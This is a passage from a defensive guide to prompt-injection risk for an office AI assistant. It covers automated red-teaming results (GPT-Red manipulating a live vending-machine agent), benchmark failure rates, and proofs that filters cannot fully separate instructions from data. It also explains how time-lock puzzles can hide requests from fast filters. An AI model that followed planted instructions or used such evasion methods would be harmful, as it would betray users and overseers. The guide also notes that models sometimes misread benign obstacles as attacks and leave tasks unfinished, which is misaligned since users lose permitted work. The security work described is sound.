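GPT-Red is a strong tester. In a copy of a public competition on indirect injection, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, none of which had been part of its training. Human testers had succeeded in 13%. OpenAI also had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

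It is harder to say how much robustness GPT-Red's attacks added. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model of four months earlier. On one class of direct attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, the success rate fell from over 95% against GPT-5.1 to under 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals. But these figures compare successive products that also differ in other ways. OpenAI had also used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.3, so the earlier models were not an untreated control group. OpenAI does not compare versions of GPT-5.6 trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks, which would be needed to isolate their effect.

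A public competition in indirect injection gives reason for caution. The security company Gray Swan ran it and designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. According to Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model. AI companies now test new models on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

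GPT-5.6, the first model trained on the finished GPT-Red's attacks, did far better than its predecessor on OpenAI's direct injection benchmark but about the same on other people's indirect attacks. This may be partly because direct and indirect injection are different problems. GPT-5.6 may also have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular style of attack.

### What the newest system cards report

The next generation did improve on the outside benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra came out in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded it in November. Astra had more GPT-Red-style training, but the version Gray Swan tested also had some of OpenAI's other safeguards switched on, so the improvement isn't all due to the model.

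OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red itself and reports the share of attempts that each model resists. The most recent figures for the cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update to the card, as reported by the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The table instead shows the share of attempts that each model failed to resist, and its GPT-5.6 row comes from TechRepublic.

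| Model | Failures, direct attacks | Failures, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 0.21% | 4.20% |

GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct attempts, in which a user challenges rules set by the system or the developer, but only 97.13% of indirect ones, in which third-party text conflicts with the user's request. Priya's firm should use the second figure, which means nearly three in every hundred attempts succeed, rather than one in ten thousand.

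A plausible reason for the gap is that in a direct conflict, the two instructions are in clearly marked parts of the prompt, so the model only has to rank them. With an email, it also has to work out which requests the user has endorsed. But the two tests use different attacks, so some of the gap may exist because one set is harder.

Both figures are averages over attacks written by practised attackers in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the probability of a breach. Most of Priya's mail contains no attack, but someone who targeted her firm could keep working on an attack until it succeeded.

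The cards also show that results depend heavily on the test. In another of OpenAI's evaluations, an agent doing a browsing task comes across a message board where posts urge it to take improper actions, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI doesn't call this a prompt injection test, but it is close to one. GPT-5.6 Sol took the improper actions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, the September version of GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%, and Astra did so in none. A firm that had read only the headline scores would not have expected the 11%. But OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so that figure is no more typical of daily use than 2.87% is.

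Claude Opus 5 did best of the models Anthropic compared in July. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The 2.0% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's card but 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's, which suggests but doesn't prove that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra.

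The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights a different result from Anthropic's card: no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents. That is impressive, but the sample is small. The scenarios are not a random sample of what an agent might meet, and even if they were, no successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

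A model can also resist injection well in one setting and poorly in another. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An office assistant that works through mail and search tools matches neither setting, so the firm would have to run its own test.

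Google has published less information that a buyer could use. VentureBeat found no absolute attack rates in the model card for Gemini 3, the generation before Google's current models. Priya's firm can't plan around a claim that a model resists injection better than its predecessor without attack rates for both.

Smaller models need particular attention because firms often choose them to save money. GPT-6 Luna's 4.20% is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic reported in August for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer model may not actually be worse, because OpenAI changes its tests and warns in its September card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The higher score is still a reason for firms to repeat their own tests before switching to a newer model.

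A model that is more suspicious of outside text can see attacks where there are none. 鲍 also reports OpenAI's observation that its newer models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. In Priya's office, an assistant might similarly mistake a genuine notice about a moved folder for an attack and leave the job unfinished.

### The proof that separation can't be guaranteed

These failure rates have fallen quickly, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that nobody can guarantee they will reach zero for models of the current design. Their theorem formalizes David C's informal argument that a language model contains no real boundary between data and instruction.

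A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers work on. In a "shared embedding", all text uses the same conversion table, so the word "send" becomes the same list of numbers whether Priya or a stranger wrote it. Position and context alter the numbers in later layers, but nothing in the design attaches an unforgeable label to each word to identify who wrote it.

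The theorem concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u′* be two versions of an untrusted text with the same meaning, such as an email in plain text and the same email in Base64. Write *C*(*s*, *u*) for the probabilities of the model's control decisions: whether to refuse, call a tool, pass the task elsewhere or write to memory. The property requires that

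*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u′*) whenever *u* and *u′* mean the same.

These decisions may depend on what an email says but must not depend on how it is encoded. The argument that no model of this design can guarantee this property has three parts.

The first concerns telling who wrote what. Suppose a detector sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to decide whether the text is trusted, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate any detector can achieve is

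½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the numbers for trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap makes the error greater than zero. For single words there plainly is overlap, because instructions and ordinary text use much the same vocabulary. Pant and colleagues found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in a collection of user messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

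Untrusted text also has to reach the part of the model that makes the decisions. In each layer, the model updates its internal values at each position using a weighted sum of values from other positions, including those in the email. Setting the weights for the email's positions to zero would prevent the assistant from using the email.

Finally, training covers a finite number of texts, while an attacker can express the same meaning in endlessly many ways. A model that behaves well on every version in the training data may still fail on a new one, because nothing in its design forces it to treat them alike.

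The result assumes that all text goes through the same computation, that the design has no unforgeable separation of trusted from untrusted text, and that the model's own computation makes the control decisions. It also assumes that the overlap persists in the later layers, where the numbers reflect context as well as the word. Pant and colleagues don't prove this last assumption, but they support it with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in which the difference between system prompts and user messages grew in the early layers and then shrank towards the output. Their measure compares averages, though, so it doesn't show how much the two distributions overlap.

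None of this shows how often a model will fail. If TV were 0.998, the lowest possible error in telling trusted from untrusted text would be 0.1%, but a mistake about who wrote a sentence does not by itself make an attack succeed. An attacker would also choose text that is easy to confuse. Pant and colleagues expect the error to approach that of random guessing as the attacker's resources grow, but they do not prove it. In their small trial, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques.

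The required property is also stricter than safety in one way and looser in another. If re-encoding an email changed the chance of an unwanted tool call from 0.01% to 0.02%, the model would violate the property, although Priya might never notice. Yet a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was worded, would satisfy it. The last step of the proof also concludes that the equality fails for some version the model has not seen, when the premises establish only that nothing guarantees the equality. The proof still supports a sound warning against treating any amount of training as a guarantee, and Pant and colleagues say that they rule out perfect prevention, not useful mitigation.

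The paper lists designs that the theorem doesn't cover. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts with a narrow connection between them, or it could be built so that untrusted positions can't influence control decisions. The paper also cites ASIDE, a 2025 design by Zverev and colleagues that gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens. These embeddings would make authorship much harder to forge, but the model would still have to learn what to do with the difference. The paper's reasoning about how the email reaches the decision implies that a label alone doesn't stop the email's influence.

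Priya's firm can use the remaining exemption now, without a new kind of model. If a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead, and the model can't change that program's rules, the theorem doesn't apply to that decision. The firm could then enforce its rule about recipients however the model interpreted the fifth email. But the model would still produce the text of Priya's summary through the shared computation.

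## Screen incoming text and know what a filter cannot do

The fifth email could still distort Priya's summary, so the firm could also try to catch such emails before the model acts on them. An input filter does this by flagging incoming text that looks like an injection. The application might then drop the flagged email, ask Priya about it or pass it to a slower check. The main kinds of filter are phrase lists, small trained classifiers, separate language models used as judges, and detectors that read the main model's internal values.

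### Phrase lists

A phrase list flags text containing wording common in known attacks, and it can run on an enormous scale. Khodayari and colleagues used one to search the web because trained detectors would have cost too much, whereas a standard algorithm can look for thousands of phrases in one pass through a page. A list can catch many simple attacks, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, though their search would have missed unfamiliar wordings.

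An attacker can get past the list with any wording the firm did not anticipate, and there are too many possible wordings to list. An instruction with six parts and ten possible wordings for each part has a million versions, even before anyone changes the order of the parts or the language.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, only 12,075 (43%) were injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. If Priya's IT department sent round a warning that included an example injection, a phrase list might well flag the warning.

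### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from examples labelled harmless or malicious. It gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags the passage if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. The classifier can recognise malicious wording that isn't on any list. Its context window is short, typically between 512 and 2,048 tokens, so the application has to split a long document into pieces or the classifier will not process the end.

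A classifier may not learn what its developers intended. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that two well-known classifiers treated words such as "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and flagged a harmless sentence for containing one. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) added attack-related keywords to harmless requests and found that some defences then refused far more of them. A filter with this weakness could block an ordinary message from Tom, such as "Ignore my last email, the visit is on the 14th."

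Moving the threshold did not fix this in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tried every value from 0 to 1 on three classifiers, using harmless texts with security-related vocabulary. The classifiers scored many of these texts as near-certain attacks, and no threshold removed the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

A good score on a public benchmark also poorly predicts how well a classifier will work inside an assistant. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Two test sets came from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu ran each benchmark's correct tool calls without a language model, so the outputs were known to be harmless, then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled any output that changed as injected. A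 third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

The table shows some of the results. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
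|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA and almost worst on AgentDojo. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated. At its default threshold, it would have interrupted 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present.

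Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks that Liu used for the test. Its training data also contained most of the attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the injections whose wording it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Its training data included structured tool outputs with planted instructions, but Liu found no overlap between that data and the benchmarks. The explanation rests on few cases because only these two detectors have enough public information about their training to check it.

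Priya's firm can use the finding that false alarms are fairly predictable. Detectors that flagged a lot of harmless text on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, and the firm can measure false alarms on its own mail without any attacks. Detection rates were much less consistent between the two benchmarks. Liu notes that they are also upper bounds, because the attacks were static.

### Filters that know what the user asked for

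Suppose someone has added a note to the project plan asking any assistant that answers questions about the site visit to copy in the safety officer. The note is part of Priya's request if she has told her assistant to follow the plan's instructions, but if she only wanted the date, she never authorised the assistant to copy anyone in. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) likewise defines an injection relative to the user's request.

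A filter that receives only the note has to give it the same score both times, so it will be wrong once. If the note is unauthorised in a share *q* of the cases where an assistant reads it, the filter's error rate is at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Better training can't lower this minimum, because the missing information is in Priya's request, which the filter doesn't see.

A second language model can judge a tool output against the user's request. Liu gave two small general-purpose models the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 55% to 57% of the AgentDojo injections and 54% to 78% of those in τ-bench. That is respectable for models with no special training, but the best dedicated detectors did better and cost less to run. Including the user's request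 doesn't help every filter. Sheltron, a small classifier, can accept the request, but when Liu supplied it, detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may not have been trained to handle the extra text.

A judge's verdict depends heavily on the question it is asked. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings of a judge's instructions and found that detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives. The wording that detected 93% also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so it would be useless in an inbox. Liu asked about actions, and one of the two judges caught only 1% of BIPIA attacks that tried to change how the model answered the user's own question. A firm that wants to protect Priya's summaries would also have to ask the judge about the answer,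 and Liu did not measure how many false alarms that would add.

The judge is also a language model reading an attacker's text. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) asks why someone who can trick the main model couldn't trick the model above it too. The attack is harder if the judge has no tools and can only answer yes or no, because the text must then mislead the judge and still work on the assistant. But the judge's design separates instructions from data no better than the assistant's does.

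### Reading the model's activations

The lists of numbers that a model's layers produce for each token are called activations, and they reflect the whole conversation so far, including the user's request. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes one such list, **h**, and computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ, as in SecAlign's loss, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that *p* is high when the latest tool result contains an injection. A probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed **h**. It does require access to the model's internals, which only the model's maker or a firm running an open model has.

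Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested the probes on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen injected case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was between 0.93 and 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

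Models often followed injections even when the probe could detect them in the models' activations. Dong and colleagues therefore had the software begin the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate per trial against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model still completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.3% when the warning appeared on every turn.

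High AUROC scores may exaggerate what a probe has learned. Kale and Vishwanath noticed that injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and make tool outputs longer. A classifier they built from seven numbers describing conversation position and text length, with no information from the model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. They then compared each attacked conversation with the same point in a run without the injection. In applications included in the training data, standard probes on six open models flagged a median of 80% of these clean cases at the default threshold. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices laid out like an attack.

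Adding such cases to the training data cut the two figures to 17% and 11%. False alarms also stayed low in unfamiliar applications, but the share of attacks caught there depended on the model and the threshold. So Dong and colleagues' probes detect something real, as the fall in successful attacks also suggests, but part of a probe's score may come from the layout of the test.

Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products. Its July system card reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against models using extended reasoning. Probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Claude Opus 5. The attacker still succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in four scenarios, down from 13 without probes. Probes helped less when the model operated a graphical interface,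 where the share for Opus 4.8 fell from 7.14% to 5.11%.

According to the card, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in auto mode, which combines probes with the classifier that checks tool calls. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a filter with high test scores can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injection. If it detects 90% of injections and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it will raise 90 true alarms and, from the 999,900 harmless documents, 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. If the false-positive rate were 0.05% instead, there would be about 500 false alarms, and about 15% of all alarms would be real.

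In general, if a share π of documents carry an injection, *d* is the detection rate and *a* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*d*π / (*d*π + *a*(1 − π))

The result depends as much on π as on the filter. Khodayari and colleagues' count works out to about eight pages per million on the open web. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) searched nearly 200,000 real CVs for hidden injections and, according to Kale and Vishwanath, found them in close to 1%. The table shows how the same hypothetical filter, which detects 90% of injections, would perform at each rate.

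| Documents carrying an injection | Real alarms at a 1% false-positive rate | Real alarms at a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per million | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| 100 per million | 0.9% | 15% |
| 1 per hundred | 48% | 95% |

A recruiter could reasonably investigate every alarm from this filter, but Priya could not. If her assistant reads 200 documents a day and 100 in a million carry an injection, a 1% false-positive rate gives her two false alarms a day and a real one about every eight weeks. She would probably be dismissing alarms unread by the time a real one arrived. Stopping the task automatically would be no better, because a request that covers 40 emails would have about a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. With a 0.05% false-positive rate, the chance is about 2%.

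### Choosing a threshold

*PromptShield* (2025) criticises the usual way of tuning a detector because it treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. The paper recommends measuring the detection rate and false-positive rate at many thresholds, then choosing one that keeps false positives low. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking texts by risk from deciding which to block. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still block too much legitimate work.

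A stricter threshold always lowers detection, and the drop can be severe. On AgentDojo, PIGuard's default threshold caught roughly three-quarters of injections but also flagged 20% of harmless outputs. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs reduced detection to the 2.1% shown earlier. The example above kept detection at 90% while the false-positive rate fell to 0.05%, which usually requires a better detector, not just a higher threshold.

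The firm should choose the threshold by testing it on its own harmless mail and files. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, it would have to screen about 6,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7%.

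The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged email. If the application deletes it, false positives have to be very rare. If a slower check follows, the first filter can flag more. Suppose the filter with the 1% false-positive rate passes its 10,089 alarms to a judge that recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. About 81 true and 500 false alarms remain, so 14% are real. At a second per check, the judge would get through all the alarms from the million documents in under three hours. This assumes that the filter and the judge make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a strangely worded but innocent email may well confuse both.

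A poorly chosen threshold sends too many tool outputs to the second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that at the default of 0.5, a standard probe would send 315,000 of every million, which would take about 88 hours to check. Their retrained probe would send 74,000.

### Models that no fast filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, more work on today's filters cannot eliminate the failures seen so far. Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model, has no access to its internals and must let ordinary prompts through. They show that for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

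The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the puzzle-maker multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only *n* and *r* must square *r* over and over, *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. The maker knows *p* and *q*, and can first replace the exponent 2^*t* by its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

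For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The slow route is to start with 2 and square it ten times, taking the remainder after division by 77 each time, which gives 16. The maker instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and only has to compute 2^4 = 16.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request with a puzzle's solution. The locked request and the puzzle together look like random digits. Since a language model uses random numbers to choose its words, the attacker can use these digits instead to generate a prompt that looks just like an innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, unlocks the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model has to decide before it has had time to solve the puzzle.

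No one would build an office assistant that treats every prompt as a possible puzzle, and Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract flaw that had once seemed theoretical. That is a good reason to look for the problem in models that weren't contrived to have it, but it doesn't show that any particular model has it. The theorem also applies only if innocent prompts vary enough to hide something in, and a form field that accepts only a date leaves hardly any room for that.

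Red Hat therefore overstates the theory when it writes that researchers have proven guardrails "will always be vulnerable". Its practical point is sounder. A filter must be quick, so it is usually less capable than the model it protects and may be unable to decode text that the model can. The Base64 version of spotlighting works only because ordinary models can decode Base64. A filter as capable as the model would avoid this gap, but would make every request slower and more expensive.

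Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or if anyone can use the model's public key to send it coded messages, no filter can find the hidden request in a feasible amount of time, even one more powerful than the model. This matters mainly to a firm whose model someone has tampered with.

Another of their theorems covers filters on outputs. For any model, they construct a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof defines harm through a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve, so the result applies where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a long business plan that subtly steers a company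 away from certain clients. They also point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a program can check the firm's rule against loading outside images by looking for the image addresses.

Their last theorem concerns filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it. It uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as written by a particular model. If a watermark can survive certain edits, a harmful request can survive a filter that is limited to those edits.

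### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, derive a limit on rewriting without any cryptography. Let *f*(*x*) measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt *x* is, and call the prompt safe if *f*(*x*) is below a limit τ. A rewriter *D* turns each prompt *x* into another prompt, *D*(*x*), before the model reads it. One would like *D* to have three properties:

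- It is continuous, so a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the rewritten version.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every response safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no rewriter can have all three, provided that *f* is continuous, some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. (They also need a technical condition that any two prompts can be separated, which ordinary spaces satisfy.)

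A simple case shows why. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with score *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5. The rewriter must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 has a score of 0.5, which is not below τ.

The general argument works the same way. Because *D* is continuous, the set of prompts it leaves unchanged is closed, meaning it includes its own edge. This set contains all the safe prompts, so it also contains the edge of the safe region. Because *f* is continuous, the safe region is open and does not include its edge. The edge can't be empty, since in a connected space the only regions that are both open and closed are the empty one and the whole space. A prompt *z* on the edge can't score below τ, or it would be inside the safe region, and it can't score above τ, because safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to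 it. So *f*(*z*) = τ, and since *D* leaves *z* unchanged, *f*(*D*(*z*)) = τ as well, and the rewritten prompt is not safe.

A rewriter can have any two of the properties at once. In the simple case, one that maps every prompt at 0.5 or above to 0 keeps safe prompts unchanged and makes every response safe, but it is not continuous at 0.5. One that maps every prompt to 0 is continuous and safe, but it is useless because it replaces the safe prompts too.

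The proof is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues have checked it by computer, but it guarantees only a failure whose score is exactly at the limit. If the firm sets the limit cautiously, a response with that score may be harmless. To show that some prompts stay above the limit, they must also assume that the score rises too steeply beyond the edge for the rewriter to bring it down. They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with a smooth rewriter. Using the theory, they predicted that three of 82 groups of prompts would remain unsafe, and all three did. Their most striking result, an exact match for 66 groups, used a "rewriter" that changed nothing, so the unsafe prompts were bound to stay unsafe.

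Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, not points in a continuous space. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. But the problem point *z* may then lie between real prompts, so nobody could type it, and a real rewriter need not behave smoothly there.

The trilemma does not apply to a classifier that refuses a prompt, because refusing is a jump, and the trilemma assumes continuity. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude output checks, human review and changes to the model or its training. Most deployed filters either pass a text or block it, so the theorem doesn't limit them. Ball and colleagues' results limit them only if the model has the right kind of hidden behaviour. For an ordinary filter on Priya's mail, missed attacks and false alarms are more pressing limits.

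Bhatt and colleagues' result for separate prompts applies to real rewriters. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts alone and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, because an unsafe prompt *u* becomes some safe prompt *D*(*u*), and *D*(*u*) itself stays unchanged. The firm would want this from a program that strips hidden text out of emails, but it means that no later check can tell from the cleaned email whether there was an attack. The firm should therefore keep the original and run its detector on that.

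## Guard the retrieval pipeline

Priya's assistant reads an email soon after someone sends it, but a line in the project plan may have been in the shared files for a year, and several people may have edited the plan in that time. The assistant reads only the passages that a search returns. The retrieval pipeline takes in documents, splits them into passages, indexes the passages, searches the index when a question arrives, and inserts the best matches into the prompt.

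### Intake

At intake, the pipeline copies each document from wherever people keep it, so anyone who can write there could have altered the text. Priya's colleagues and Tom could have altered the project plan, for example. The simplest defence is to let fewer people write to the sources the assistant uses. If the firm indexed only a folder of approved plans that three managers can edit, Tom couldn't add text to it, though a manager could still paste in something he wrote. The assistant would also stop finding useful drafts that people keep elsewhere.

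The best time to attach an origin label is at intake, when the pipeline still has a record of the file's location, editors and permitted readers. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) attaches ownership details at this point and copies them to every passage. The label identifies whose text it is but doesn't show whether the text is harmful.

The firm can also scan each document with the filters it uses on mail. This scan can be slow and thorough because nobody is waiting for an answer, but it covers only the version the pipeline copied, not an edit Tom makes the next day. The pipeline can keep a fingerprint of each file's contents and rescan the file when the fingerprint changes. It should also rescan old files when the firm installs a better filter. Even with rescanning, an intake scan checks each document alone, which is a weakness because the model reads passages from several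 documents together.

### Splitting and indexing

Splitting a document into passages separates text from its context. A date that the plan lists under "Cancelled visits" may end up in a passage without that heading. The firm should scan the passages as well as the whole documents, since the model will read the passages. A passage may also have several authors. Unless the pipeline records who wrote each line, it has to label the passage as no more trustworthy than its least trusted author, so a single comment from Tom makes a whole paragraph of the plan untrusted.

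The index usually stores each passage as a vector, a list of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Outsiders can't normally write to the index directly. The more common problem is that the index is a copy of the files and can become outdated. If the firm corrects a document or ends Tom's access to it, searches may keep using the old text or permissions until the index updates.

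In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) argue against keeping vectors in one database and permissions in another, and instead store the text, permissions and vectors in a single database. In their tests on 50,000 documents, this kept the data consistent, stopped leakage between customers, and cut the time for searches limited to one customer by 74%.

A common type of index hides deleted vectors but keeps them until someone rebuilds the index, according to research described in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences for retrieval pipelines. Until then, a person with access to the index may be able to reconstruct some of the deleted text.

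### Search

A search engine ranks passages by relevance, and the most relevant passage may be one that the user has no right to read. Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition as a formula. For a question *q* from user *u*, the search should return only

{ *d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where θ is the relevance threshold and *P* is the access policy. They tested this on 300 documents belonging to three invented departments, with 300 questions in which someone from one department asked about another's files. Without the permission check, between 98% and 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds that a model may take to reply.

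The permission check also held in 90 cases where the request itself contained an injection. Without it, 62% to 80% of those requests retrieved another department's data. The database looks up the user's permissions, so the wording of a request doesn't change which data the user is allowed to retrieve. But these tests cover only users who try to get other people's files. A permission check doesn't stop an instruction planted in a file that Priya is allowed to read.

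The timing of the filter also matters. Suppose the software fetches the five closest passages and then removes those that the user may not read. If the user may read a tenth of the collection, and permissions are unrelated to relevance, all five will be forbidden in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of searches. Arceo and Narsing measured the same effect. Filtering after the search kept forbidden text out. It lost nothing with 100 passages, but with 50,000 it found only 0.2% of the relevant ones. They recommend a database that applies the permissions while it searches.

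Liu and colleagues report a worse result from another study, in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The two findings may be compatible, because filtering after retrieval is safe only if nothing else in the application can read the retrieved list before the filter runs.

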